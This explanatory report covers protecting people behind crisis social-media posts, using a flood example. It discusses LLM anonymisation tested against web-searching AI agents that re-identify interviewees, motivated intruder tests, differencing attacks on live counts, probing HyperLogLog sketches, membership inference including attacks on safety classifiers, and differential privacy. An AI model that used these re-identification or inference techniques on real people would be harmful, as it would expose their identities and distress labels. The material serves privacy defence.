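Tools that remove more identifying detail usually also destroy more useful content. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured both effects on 53 interview transcripts from which an AI agent had already identified the speaker. They ran several anonymisers on the transcripts, then had three models with web search try to identify the speakers again. To measure how much useful content survived, they checked whether another model could still recover facts about the speakers' backgrounds together with what they had said.

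| Method | Speakers identified afterwards, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Language model with a detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Language model with a minimal instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own system | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

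AURA first looks for the details that make a particular transcript identifiable, rather than relying only on a fixed list, and then rewrites just those passages. This seems right for the baker, since no standard list includes sourdough starters. Similarly, Krčo and colleagues found that a tool that repeatedly rewrites text left only 2% of people identifiable when they told it exactly which kinds of detail to remove, but 56% when they gave it a generic list.

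These interviews were a hard test because they were unusually identifiable, but they were also long. A long interview can still be worth reading after losing a quarter of its information, whereas a four-sentence flood post may lose the one sentence that showed distress. Rewriting "Dad keeps asking where Mum is" as "a relative is confused" protects the family but removes most of the grief. The office should therefore run the distress classifier on the original post, then anonymise the copies that people will read. If it wants to train a classifier on anonymised posts, it should first check how many labels change.

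Sending the posts to a company's language model would also disclose them to that company. Li and colleagues found that AURA worked about as well with models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so the office doesn't have to send the posts to a company.

### A test to run before release

Before the office gives a university a file of de-identified posts, it can hire someone to try to identify the people in it. Data protection specialists call this a motivated intruder test, and Krčo and colleagues note that the UK regulator's guidance now requires testers to consider language models.

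1. **Choose the posts.** Draw one sample at random to estimate the overall risk. Add a second sample of the posts most likely to fail, from small districts, with unusual words or with other people mentioned. If the release is only ten quotations, test all ten.
2. **Choose two testers.** One is an outsider who is good at searching. The other knows the region and already has permission to see the data, because showing the posts to an ordinary neighbour would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.
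3. **Set the attack.** Give each tester a fixed time per post. They search for whole phrases and fragments, on general search engines and on the platform itself, with the dates and place filled in. They also try at least two language models with web access, under terms that stop the providers from keeping the text. In Li and colleagues' test, one model identified 26 speakers after Presidio and another identified 40.
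4. **Record guesses before checking them.** The testers write down an account or a name and how sure they are. They contact nobody. A colleague who holds the codes marks the answers, counting wrong names as well, since a wrong guess attaches a distress label to a stranger.
5. **Check for deleted posts.** Reagle found quotations whose authors had since deleted the originals. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* suggests confirming just before publication that every quoted post still exists, and dropping those that don't.

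The team has to decide beforehand what result would stop the release. Krčo and colleagues cite a limit from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which accepts a re-identification risk of up to 5%. If testers could trace 5% of all the posts, a random sample of 60 would contain no traceable post only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Failing to trace any of the 60 is fair evidence that the true rate is below 5%, at least for these testers and today's tools. But if the file held one post from each account, 5% would be 600 people. Similar evidence for a rate below 1% would require testers to fail on about 300 posts, and a 1% rate would still mean 120 people.

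If a tester identifies the author of a post, the team should do more than delete that post. It should work out which rule failed to conceal the author, apply the correction to the whole file and test again with fresh posts. If testers keep identifying authors, the office should withhold the text and release only counts.

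## Publishing counts instead of posts

The health office can publish counts far more safely than quotations, because nobody can find the baker by typing "32" into a search engine. But every count comes from people's distress labels, and comparing two counts can reveal one person's label. The risk depends on what the office counts, how finely it divides the region and the day, and how often it updates the figures.

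### What each choice costs a responder

*Privacy-Aware Visualization of Volunteered Geographic Information (VGI) to Analyze Spatial Activity* (Dunkel, Löchner and Burghardt, 2020) describes three common units: posts, users and user-days, which count each user once for every day they post. If the baker posts eight times in one night, a count of distressed posts may rise by eight, but a count of distressed accounts rises by only one. Counting accounts is usually better for the health office, because each person affects the total less and one frequent poster can't make a whole district look distressed.

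| Choice | Safer option | What a responder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Accounts, not posts | A sign that someone keeps asking for help |
| Area | Districts, not streets | The street where counsellors should start |
| Time window | A day, not an hour | Early warning of panic after an evacuation order |
| Minimum count | No figure below ten | The smallest districts, which may be the most isolated |
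| Raw data | Delete posts and labels after counting | The chance to recount if the classifier was wrong |

Even a large area can contain few users. Dunkel and colleagues mapped about 48 million location-tagged photos and videos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, in squares 100 km wide. More than a quarter of the squares with any data had only one user. This exposed only 1,833 people, or 0.3% of all users, but a map-maker who checked only the average square would have missed them.

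A minimum count is meant to catch such cases. Five people is a common rule of thumb, and Dunkel and colleagues released only squares with at least 100 users. Instead of leaving small areas blank, an office can merge them with their neighbours. Burghardt and Dunkel (2022), in *Ethical Analysis of Geosocial Data to Balance Social and Individual Interests*, suggest a grid that automatically uses larger squares where data are sparse. If two districts are merged, counsellors learn that someone in the merged districts needs them, but not which district to visit first. The office can give its own teams finer figures than it publishes, as long as few people see them.

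Deleting the raw data is the hardest choice to reverse. If the office discovers on day six that its classifier has been missing posts in a local dialect, it can't correct the totals for the first five days. A small sample of posts, kept for 30 days, would show how large the error was but wouldn't allow a full recount.

### How two totals reveal one label

Suppose the office publishes a live map, updated every five minutes, of how many accounts in each district the classifier has flagged as distressed since midnight. One district shows 31 accounts at 14:00 and 32 at 14:05. An observer looks at the platform and sees that only one new account posted publicly in the district between those times, and that none of the earlier accounts posted again. The observer now knows that the classifier flagged the new account. If the count had stayed at 31, the observer would have learned that the classifier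 had not flagged that account.

This comparison attack is harder against a private database. Someone who compares two totals from a hospital must also find out which patient arrived in between, which the hospital doesn't publish. On a social media platform, an observer can see who posted and when, so they need only the map and the platform's search function. The attack can still fail if the observer misses a post or doesn't know which district the software assigned it to. It works best when the post names a place, as requests for help often do.

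The observer could also run their own classifier on the post, but that would produce only the observer's guess. The map reveals the health office's judgement, which a relative or lender might take more seriously. If the office ran a public classifier on the post alone, the map would add little to what the observer could find out without it.

A minimum count of ten doesn't stop the attack, because the attack uses the difference between two counts, and 31 and 32 are both above ten. The minimum can also leak information itself, because when a district goes from blank to "10", anyone watching knows that the account that just posted was the tenth. An observer may also be able to work out a hidden count. If the map gives a regional total of 612 and the 24 visible districts add up to 605, the blank district has seven. The minimum also doesn't protect a district where twelve accounts posted and the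 map shows twelve flags, which reveals that all twelve were flagged.

Rounding to the nearest ten would turn both 31 and 32 into 30, but the displayed count would still jump to 40 when the true count reached 35. Because anyone can post, an attacker could open fake accounts and write despairing messages until that happened. Nine more fake accounts would bring the true count to 44, and the display would then change to 50 when the classifier flagged the next real account. Rounding therefore slows the attack without preventing it, though few people would go to this trouble to learn one label.

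Publishing once a day is a stronger protection, since the observer no longer sees a total before and after each post. The office could also wait until at least 20 new accounts have posted in a district before updating its figure. Both rules slow the responder down, and both fail if the office later corrects old totals. If the baker deletes a post and the office reissues that day's figure as 31 instead of 32, anyone who noticed the deletion learns the post's label. The office should erase its copy of the post but leave the published total alone. Even then, someone who can guess most of the other labels in a small district may work out the remaining one, which is why statisticians add random noise to totals.

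### Counting accounts without keeping a list

The office may also want to know how many different accounts it flagged over the ten days. It can't add up the daily totals, because the baker, flagged on days three to six, would count four times. The simplest way to count each account once is to keep a list of flagged accounts, but the office should avoid keeping one.

Dunkel and colleagues propose using HyperLogLog, an algorithm that estimates how many distinct items a collection contains without storing a list of them. It keeps a compact record known as a sketch, which is a row of small numbers called registers. Each username goes through the same steps:

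1. **Scramble the username.** A hash function turns it into a string of zeros and ones that looks random. The same username always produces the same string.
2. **Choose a register.** The first few digits of the string determine which register to use.
3. **Find the first 1.** The software looks at the remaining digits and notes where the first 1 appears. If the baker's remaining digits begin 0001, the answer is four.
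4. **Keep the highest number.** The register stores four unless it already holds a higher number. The software can then discard the username and the string.

Long runs of zeros are rare. Only one string in eight has its first 1 in the fourth position or later, so high numbers in many registers mean that many different accounts have been added. A formula uses the registers to estimate how many. If the baker posts again, the same string leads to the same register and number, so the estimate doesn't change. To combine two days or two districts, the software takes the higher number in each register, so it never counts an account twice.

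The typical error is 1.04 divided by the square root of the number of registers. With 2,048 registers, that is about 2.3%. In the Flickr data, the sketch estimated 589,475 users when there were 581,099, an error of 1.4%. Estimates of how many users two or more countries had in common had errors of up to 16%, partly because the map squares didn't follow national borders.

### The disaster-management case study

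Löchner, Fathi and colleagues (2020), in *Case study on privacy-aware social media data processing in disaster management*, applied the method to 72.7 million German-language tweets from the first five months of 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading. They compared exact and estimated numbers of posts for the ten most common hashtags. Four of them were:

| Hashtag | Exact count | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
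| #corona | 755,797 | 763,316 | +1.0% |
| #coronavirus | 614,201 | 609,185 | −0.8% |
| #polizei (police) | 185,625 | 185,865 | +0.1% |
| #berlin | 183,407 | 192,788 | +5.1% |

The average error across all ten hashtags was about 2%, and #berlin had the largest. Errors of this size would hardly matter on a national map. They could matter to someone choosing between two districts with similar totals, because they can reverse the order of the two. The sketch put #berlin almost 7,000 posts ahead of #polizei when #berlin was actually behind.

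The researchers also held a group discussion with members of two German Virtual Operations Support Teams, the volunteers who monitor social media for control rooms. The volunteers spent most of their time examining single posts, images and videos, although the researchers had expected them to work mainly with large data sets. To judge whether a post was genuine, they checked how old the account was, which languages it used and whether its owner ever seemed to sleep. They worried that they would lose important information because of privacy rules. They also sometimes trained on archived posts, which a sketch can't replace.

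Löchner and colleagues concluded that the teams could still work with HyperLogLog, since the software could use sketches to spot a pattern and then fetch the relevant posts from the platform. That is plausible for the health office, which needs totals, but less convincing for a control room. In the researchers' example, the software lists user IDs with each user's post count, so it can look up the most active user. Such a list still identifies accounts, even if sketches replace the posts. The volunteers discussed the idea but paid little attention to the sample data, so the study doesn't show how well they would work with sketches during a disaster.

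### What someone holding the sketch can still test

Nobody can read a list of names from a sketch, but someone who has the sketch can check it for a name they already know. They scramble the baker's username in the same way, add it to a copy and see whether any register changes. If one does, the baker was not in the original; otherwise, the baker probably was.

The test is very effective on small groups. Suppose the office keeps a sketch of the 32 accounts it flagged in one district. Those accounts fill at most 32 of the sketch's 2,048 registers. If the baker isn't among them, the baker's username has at least a 98% chance of landing on an empty register and changing the sketch. An employee who thought there was a 10% chance that the baker had been flagged, and then saw no change, could raise that estimate to about 88%.

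Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin (2018), in *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy*, found the same problem in simulations that used Google's default setting. For sketches of fewer than 1,000 users, an attacker who saw no change could be nearly certain that the person was included. The average district in the flood has only 480 accounts. Larger sketches protect most people better, but at every size tested, at least 1,000 possible users remained easy to detect because their strings contained unusually long runs of zeros.

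Dunkel and colleagues tried the test on one of their own team, Alex, assuming that an attacker had obtained a sketch containing only Alex. A match for San Francisco on a particular day revealed almost nothing, because that square contained 209,581 user-days and many squares Alex hadn't visited also matched. A match for Cabo Verde, which only 56 users had visited, was more revealing. The attacker couldn't be completely sure, because 14 other squares with fewer than 56 users matched by mistake. But thousands of squares were that small, so 14 false matches gave Alex little protection.

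Desfontaines and colleagues proved that this weakness affects any method, not just HyperLogLog, that counts distinct people accurately and lets analysts merge the results. Such a method must keep some trace of who it has already counted, or it would count them again. The researchers conclude that organisations should protect sketches as carefully as raw data.

Two precautions make the test harder. The office can mix a secret key into each username before scrambling it, as Dunkel and colleagues did, so that someone who steals the sketch can't scramble the baker's name correctly. It can also give analysts a tool that only merges sketches and reports estimates, without showing them the registers. The key has to stay the same for as long as the office wants to merge sketches, and whoever controls it can still run the test. Public posts may also let a thief get around the key. If the office keeps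 a sketch for each street and hour, and the baker was the only person to post from Mill Lane at 2 a.m., the sketch for that hour contains only the baker's scrambled name. A thief could then look for that name in the sketch of flagged accounts.

An account also can't be removed from a sketch. If the baker opts out after the count, the office can't delete the baker's mark from the register, because other accounts may have left the same mark. A builder should therefore treat sketches as pseudonymised data and set a date for deleting them. If the office needs only the day's total for each district, it should store the plain number, which takes less space and doesn't let an attacker test whether a particular account was counted.

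### Finding a person in location totals

An attacker may not need the sketch. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested whether published totals alone could reveal that a particular person's movements were included in them. This attack, called membership inference, is harmful when membership is itself sensitive, for example if the totals describe people with Alzheimer's disease. In the flood example, anyone can see that the baker posted, so the sensitive fact is whether the baker's account was flagged.

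The researchers used a month of journeys by 10,000 frequent users of London's public transport and three weeks of data from 534 San Francisco taxis. They counted how many members of a group were at each station, or in each part of the city, every hour. They trained software to distinguish counts that included a target person from counts that didn't. They measured success with a score called AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

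In one scenario, the attacker knew the real movements of 1,100 of the London travellers, including the target, for the same week as the totals. With the best type of classifier, the average score was 0.99 for groups of ten, 0.94 for groups of 50 and 0.83 for groups of 100. For groups of 1,000, the average was close to what guessing would achieve, although the attacker could score above 0.6 for 60% of the targets by choosing the best classifier for each one.

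In another scenario, the attacker had earlier totals for the same groups and knew which groups had included the target. The average score was 0.99 even for groups of 9,500, but this is best read as a worst case. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) criticises the scenario as unrealistic, because the attacker would need hundreds of such totals and nobody has a reason to publish who was in each.

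Regular habits made people easier to find. For groups of 1,000 Londoners whose earlier totals the attacker knew, the score was 0.97 on a Monday and 0.80 on a Saturday. Taxis, which go wherever their passengers want, were harder to pick out than commuters. A flood also disrupts people's routines, which should help to hide them.

The flood map also gives an attacker far less data. A week of London data contained almost 98,000 hourly figures, whereas the health office plans to publish 250 totals, only ten of them for the baker's district. We therefore can't use the London scores to judge how easily someone could find the baker. But public posts would give an attacker much of the knowledge that the first scenario assumed, including when the baker and the neighbours posted and often where. If the office published hourly figures, the map would contain 6,000 totals, and the attack would become more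 realistic.

### When a total labels a neighbourhood

Even if nobody can work out a single account's label, the map may still show district 9 in dark red for ten days. An insurer or employer could then treat everyone who lives there as a risk, including people who have never used social media. Burghardt and Dunkel cite Crawford and Finn's warning that others could use crisis posts to discriminate in employment, property and health insurance.

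Burghardt and Dunkel give the example of a map of the words and emoji that people used at a public viewpoint and park. One emoji was a syringe, which might refer to drug use. If the authorities investigated the park as a result, everyone who went there could be affected, whatever the people who posted the emoji had meant. The example is hypothetical, and they report no case in which this happened.

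Data protection law offers little help here, because the EDPB's criteria concern conclusions about identifiable people, not districts. Counting more people also doesn't correct a biased classifier. If the software misclassifies a local dialect as despair, it will do so throughout the neighbourhood, and the map will look more convincing as more residents post.

The office can reduce this harm by showing on the map both how many accounts were flagged and how many posted in each district. Thirty flagged accounts are half of those that posted in a district with 60, but only 5% in a district with 600. The office should also state in the map's title that software flagged the posts, because "distressed districts" sounds like a finding about everyone who lives there.

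Burghardt and Dunkel suggest leaving out sensitive places and topics, or merging them into broader categories, such as counting the syringe emoji as "medical". They also warn that leaving out a vulnerable group can put it at a disadvantage when officials make decisions, unless officials learn about its needs another way. For example, a district missing from the map might get no counsellors.

The health office could show the district map only to the people who place the counselling teams, and give the public a single figure for the region. That would keep the map from insurers, but it would also prevent residents of district 9 from checking whether the office had sent help where its own figures showed a need.

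## Adding noise to published counts: differential privacy

The health office could publish its district map and still hide the baker's label by adding a random number to each total. Suppose the classifier flags 32 accounts in district 9 on day four, including the baker's. The office draws 9 and publishes 41. A neighbour who knows the other 31 flagged accounts can't work out the baker's label by subtraction, because a true count of 31 and a draw of 10 would also give 41.

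If the noise never changed the count by more than one, that neighbour could work out from a published 33 that the true count was 32 and that the baker was flagged. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result, and that limit determines how much noise the office needs.

### The definition

Imagine two copies of the office's table for the whole flood, identical except that one contains nothing from the baker's account. Under differential privacy, any map the office might publish must be almost as likely to come from one copy as from the other. The same must hold for every other account. In symbols:

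P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

- D is the table with the baker's account and D′ is the table without it. The rule must also hold with the two swapped.
- M is the whole procedure that turns a table into a map, including the random noise.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all maps that show more than 40 in district 9.
- P is the probability of getting a result in that set. It depends only on the noise, because the tables are fixed.
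- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and e is the constant 2.718.

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the baker can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10, up to about 22,000 times. If the neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that the baker was flagged, a map with ε = 0.1 could raise that estimate to at most 52.5%, and one with ε = 1 to at most 73%. These limits hold no matter how much the neighbour already knows about everyone else, which is the main advantage of differential privacy over rounding or a minimum count.

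The definition does not specify what data the two tables differ by. That data is called the unit of privacy, and here it is everything from one account over the ten days. If the unit were one post, or one account's posts on one day, the same ε would give the baker much less protection.

### How much noise the flood map needs

The usual way to make counts differentially private is the Laplace mechanism. The office adds to each count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity (the most that one account can change the results) divided by ε, and its standard deviation is about 1.41 times the scale.

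Each account counts in at most one district a day, so removing an account changes the day's 25 totals by at most one altogether. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and each district's count can use the day's full ε. The office does have to divide its total ε among the ten days, because the baker may be in the count on all of them and, under simple composition, the ε values of separate releases add up. If ε = 1 is to cover the whole flood, each day gets 0.1, and the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14.

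| Flagged accounts | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 370 to 430 |
| 32 | 44% | 2 to 62 |
| 6 | 236% | −24 to 36 |

The noise is tolerable for a district with 400 distressed accounts. For a district with six, the published figure would be negative more than a quarter of the time, and nobody could use it to decide where to place a counsellor. A count of 32 would be only slightly more useful. If two districts had 50 and 30 flagged accounts, the map would rank them in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

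The office may replace negative figures with zero, because processing a noisy figure doesn't use any more of the budget as long as the office doesn't go back to the true data. But this replacement introduces a bias, because a district with no flagged accounts would show five on average. The office must also draw the noise for each total only once. If its website drew a new number whenever someone reloaded the page, a visitor could average the results and recover the true count.

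### Hourly figures and what can be recovered

An hourly map would need 240 releases over the ten days. With simple composition, each release gets ε = 1/240 and the noise's standard deviation rises to about 339, enough to obscure almost every district's count.

Simple composition sets the noise for the worst case, in which every release reveals as much as possible about the same person. That case is very unlikely, so better methods add a small number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the definition, which allows a slight chance of exceeding the limit. If the noise follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, its standard deviation then grows with the square root of the number of releases. With δ at one in a million, the standard deviation falls from 339 to about 65 for hourly figures, but only from 14 to 13 for ten daily releases, so the daily map would gain little.

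| Plan, with ε = 1 for everything from one account | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Hourly totals, simple composition | 339 |
| Hourly totals, Gaussian noise, δ = one in a million | 65 |
| Totals every six hours | 57 |
| Daily totals | 14 |
| Daily totals, with each account counted on at most three days | 4.2 |
| Two five-day totals, with each account counted once in each | 2.8 |

The last two plans would require the office to keep track of which accounts it had already counted, which conflicts with giving every account a new code each day. The three-day limit would also drop the baker from the count on day six, after flags on days three, four and five, so the map would understate lasting distress.

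Merging districts increases the count without increasing the noise. Five districts with 32 flagged accounts each have 160 together, and a standard deviation of 14 is 9% of that. The office has to merge the districts before it adds noise, because if a reader adds up five separately published figures, the errors combine to a standard deviation of about 32.

### When one account writes 40 posts

Counting posts instead of accounts requires much more noise. If 40 distressed posts can come from one account in a day, removing that account can lower the day's total by 40. To give the account the same protection, the office would have to raise the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 566.

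If the office left the noise at 14, its claim of ε = 0.1 would be true only for a single post. For all 40 posts together, the limit for that day would be 40 × 0.1 = 4, and e⁴ is about 55. The people who post most would therefore have the least protection, and in a flood they may be the people in the most trouble. Counting at most three posts per account per day would bring the standard deviation down to 42, but counting accounts instead of posts is still simpler and more accurate.

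### Whether noise makes sense when the posts are public

The main objection to adding noise is that anyone can read the baker's post. Noise in a district total can't make the post private, so the office has to be clear about what the noise would protect.

Noise protects the distress label that the office gave the baker, which the baker didn't publish. If the office also linked accounts to private data, such as calls to a counselling line, noise would limit what the totals revealed about that data. It can also make it harder to tell whether someone was included in a sensitive count, such as the number of accounts that mentioned suicidal thoughts.

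Noise doesn't stop an outsider from running another classifier on the baker's post, and it gives almost no protection if the office's classifier is public and uses only the text. People mentioned in the post also get less protection. The baker's father may appear in posts from four accounts, and removing one account leaves the other three, so the limit for information about him is 4ε instead of ε. All four posts also remain online.

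Zhang (2017), in *Private Social Network Data Sharing*, argues that a complete collection of public posts is more dangerous than the posts themselves. A manual search usually finds only a limited sample, but a burglar with every post about holidays from one area could look for all the empty houses. Even if codes replaced the account names, the burglar could trace the accounts by searching for the text of their posts, so Zhang adds noise to a table of which words each user wrote. In one test, this cut privacy leakage by 64.1% while lowering classification accuracy by only 1.61%. The argument about completeness is sound, but it applies to files with a row for each user. The health office avoids that danger by publishing only totals.

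Deletion is a better reason for adding noise to totals. If the baker deletes the post, an outsider without a copy can no longer classify it, but an exact total stays on the office's website. A neighbour who remembers who posted that day could still use that total to work out the baker's label. The objection is therefore strong against adding noise to the output of a public classifier, but much weaker when the classifier is private, the labels carry official weight or the system uses private data.

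### Comparison with the regulators' test

The EDPB's with-and-without test, described earlier, compares the same two tables as differential privacy does. If a lender sees that most people in district 9 are distressed and guesses that the baker is too, neither counts this as a breach of the baker's privacy.

The EDPB's test examines one inference about one person, whereas differential privacy covers every account and every possible inference in advance, including trivial ones. Noise also complicates the EDPB's test, because two runs of the same procedure would produce different maps even if the baker's data made no difference. The office would therefore have to compare the probabilities of results, not just two maps.

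The EDPB adds in a footnote that published data should count as relating to a person only if they significantly change an observer's belief, and suggests that the change should be enough to act on. A rise from 50% to 52.5% would rarely be enough, but a system with ε = 10 permits a rise to near certainty. The draft doesn't set an acceptable ε, so an office can't prove that its map is anonymous just by saying it used differential privacy.

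Differential privacy has a practical advantage for an office that deletes its data. Once the posts and labels are gone, nobody can rerun the procedure with the baker's data left out. The EDPB then lets the office argue that an observer could have drawn the same inference from general knowledge. An office that used differential privacy would also have a limit that it calculated beforehand and that still holds after the deletion.

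### A test on disaster decisions

In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023) tested whether noise would change decisions about aid. They used mobile phone records from Afghanistan and Rwanda, which show roughly where someone was when they made a call. They counted each day's trips between regions, added Laplace noise, rounded the results and set every figure below 15 to zero. The privacy guarantee covered individual trips, and they tried ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

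In one simulation, an aid agency had to choose the three regions that the most people were leaving after a 2008 earthquake in Rwanda or during a 2015 battle in Afghanistan. With ε = 0.5, 90% to 100% of the choices based on the noisy counts matched those based on the exact counts. Estimates of the total number of trips out of all regions were 2.5% to 8.3% too low. Much of this error came from the cut-off at 15. The estimates for the Afghan battle were closest to the true total with the most noise, because it lifted more small counts above the cut-off.

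The other simulation, a harder test, used 305 days of Afghan records to model an epidemic in which officials imposed restrictions wherever the estimated infection rate exceeded 20%. At ε = 0.5, province-level decisions based on the noisy counts matched those based on the exact counts 96% to 99% of the time. For the smaller districts, the match fell to between 72% and 91%, and even these figures overstate how well the noisy counts worked because they include all the days when neither set of counts led to restrictions. When the epidemic began in Hirat, the noisy district data triggered on average only 35% of the restrictions that the exact data would have.

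These results suggest that noise has little effect on choosing the few worst-hit places, provided their counts stand out. Deciding separately for every small district is much less reliable. The comparison is with exact phone data rather than actual need, so even a perfect match would not show that aid reached the right people.

Kohli and colleagues also ran the membership attack that Pyrgelis and colleagues had used on transport data. The attacker tried to tell whether each of 100 phone users had travelled on a given day. Noise barely reduced the better attack's score, from 0.643 on exact counts to between 0.626 and 0.636 on noisy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

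The noise may still have worked. If someone's single trip were the only clue, ε = 0.1 would limit the attacker's score to about 0.525. The rest of the score probably came from patterns that many people shared, such as travelling at the same times of year, which differential privacy doesn't hide. The exact counts also covered about seven million people, so one person's trips had little effect on them.

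The choice of unit is a bigger concern, because ε is set per trip rather than per person. The average person made 14 trips between provinces during the 305 days, so at ε = 0.5 per trip, their total ε was 7. Under Kohli and colleagues' definition, this limits what an adversary gains to a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, not the factor of seven they report. A short release lowers the total considerably. For the week of the Afghan battle, the average was only 0.13.

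They suggest choosing ε based on how much error responders can accept. To be 95% sure that a count is within 10 of the truth, ε must be at least 0.285. In the flood, that would add up to 2.85 over ten days, almost three times the budget. They also warn that choosing ε by looking at the real data can leak information, so the health office should test its settings on an earlier flood.

### What the large platforms have released

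Google and Facebook used differential privacy in several public data sets during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google counted visits to places such as shops, parks and workplaces by people who had turned on their location history. For visits to public places, Google counted each person in at most four combinations of place and category a day at each geographic level. It used ε = 1.76 for those visits and 0.44 each for workplaces and time at home, or 2.64 in total. Google added noise with a standard deviation of 6.4 to counts of visits in a US county, half as much as it added to national counts, because it gave the smaller areas a larger share of ε.

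Google also released trends in symptom searches. *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes using ε = 1.68 to protect one day of each user's symptom searches. These search data are closer to a distress map than mobility data are, because a search can reveal something about a person's health.

Facebook's Movement Range Maps showed how much people were moving and how many stayed near home. Herdağdelen, Dow and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting privacy in Facebook mobility data during the COVID-19 response*, report ε = 1 for each measure, or 2 in total. To limit the noise, Facebook counted at most 200 map squares per person per day. It then divided the noisy sums by the exact number of people in each region, a step that the stated ε doesn't cover.

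Meta's *Movement Distribution* (2022) describes the successor, which uses one random location per person per day and a stated ε of 1. However, Meta adds noise to both the number of people in each distance band and the total for the area. Each person is counted in both figures, so simple composition would seem to give an ε of 2.

| Release | Unit of privacy | Stated ε | Sum over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
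| Google mobility reports | One user's data for one day | 2.64 | 26.4 |
| Google symptom searches | One user's symptom searches for one day | 1.68 | 16.8 |
| Facebook Movement Range Maps | One user's data for one day | 2 | 20 |
| Meta Movement Distribution | One user's data for one day | 1 | 10 |
| Flood map | One account's data for ten days | 1 | 1 |

The flood map and Meta's newer release both have ε = 1, but the flood map's guarantee is much stronger because its budget covers all ten days. If the health office used ε = 1 every day, as Meta does, the standard deviation would drop from 14 to 1.4 and even the district with six flagged accounts would have a usable figure. However, ε would then total 10, which gives very little protection to anyone in the count every day. Other releases also state a δ. *Mapping seasonal human mobility across Africa using mobile phone location history* used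 Google data with ε = 0.66 and a δ so small that it makes no practical difference.

Meta protects the detailed maps it shares with disaster responders differently. According to Facebook's *Privacy Matters* (2020), the company protected location data sets by smoothing the data and avoiding sparsely populated map squares, while public mobility data sets also got differential privacy. Responders still use the detailed counts. While firefighters were still containing a fire in May 2026, CrisisReady's *Sandy Fire, Southern California, United States* (2026) compared the number of active Facebook users nearby with the number before the fire.

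Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, used the same kind of data to study the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Meta had counted users every eight hours in squares about 2.4 km wide, withheld counts below ten, added random noise and blended each square with its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues don't give an ε in their description of these steps, so a reader can't calculate how much protection the noise provided.

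The data still showed that in western Altadena, where the evacuation order didn't come until 3:25 a.m., the evacuation rate began to rise only after the order. Fifteen of the 17 people who died in the Eaton fire were in this area. But the cut-off meant that if the number of users in a square fell from 20 to five because people had fled, the second figure would be missing. Jiang and colleagues left out squares with many gaps and filled the gaps in the rest with the average of the days before and after, which could hide some of the departures they wanted to measure.

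### Why small communities lose the most

The Laplace mechanism adds the same amount of noise to a count of six as to a count of 400, so small communities get the least reliable figures. Kohli and colleagues saw this in their epidemic simulation. Decisions were less accurate when the epidemic started in Hirat, where 3,733 trips began on an average day, than when it started in Kabul, where 18,602 did. In Meta's Movement Distribution data, about 10% of the figures for people more than 100 km from home can be negative, because so few people travel that far.

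Cut-offs can do even more damage. Andrich, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data for Population Mapping*, examined Meta's crisis counts for the Philippines on one night in May 2020. Excluding uninhabited areas and water, about 37% of the map squares had no figure because Meta had withheld counts below ten. Most of these gaps were in rural, thinly populated places. Estimating the missing numbers statistically added only 0.4% to the number of users, but among municipalities with fewer than 10,000 people, it increased the number with data by 11.8%.

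Andrich and colleagues describe Meta's method as differential privacy, but the steps they list are smoothing and a cut-off, and neither meets the definition by itself. Their study is therefore strong evidence that cut-offs remove small communities from the published data, but it doesn't measure the effect of noise. Their remedy, estimating the missing figures, worked partly because they had months of data for the same squares, which a ten-day flood doesn't provide.

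The health office can reduce the harm by using exact totals to place its own counsellors and adding noise only to the public map. Charities and residents would still depend on the public map, where a small district in serious trouble could appear as zero. Google replaced a percentage change with an asterisk if noise gave it at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points. The office could likewise mark a district "too few accounts to measure" and arrange for someone to telephone or visit. It should base that mark on the noisy figure, because a mark based on the true count could reveal the label that the noise was meant to hide.

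## Training a distress classifier with differential privacy

Adding noise to the district totals doesn't protect the people whose posts are used to train the classifier. Suppose that after the flood, counsellors label posts from the 12,000 accounts, and the health office uses them to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on new examples). The office then offers the model to other regions. Even if the office has deleted the posts by then, the model may still contain information from them.

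### What a trained model can reveal

A distress classifier returns only labels and confidence scores, so it can't repeat memorised passages from its training data, as a model that writes text can. But someone who already has the text of a post can use membership inference to test whether the post was in the training set.

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested a membership inference attack on the kind of classifier that chatbot companies use to flag harmful or distressed conversations. The attacker submits a text and compares the classifier's confidence with that of a second classifier trained on similar but separate data. If only the first is confident, the text was probably in its training data. The researchers concentrated on texts that a third classifier found hard to label, because high confidence in those cases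 is difficult to explain without memorisation. For a classifier trained partly on emotional-support conversations, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as distressed, while wrongly picking out 5% of conversations from outside the training set. It identified 3.5 times as many of the distressed training conversations as the best existing method.

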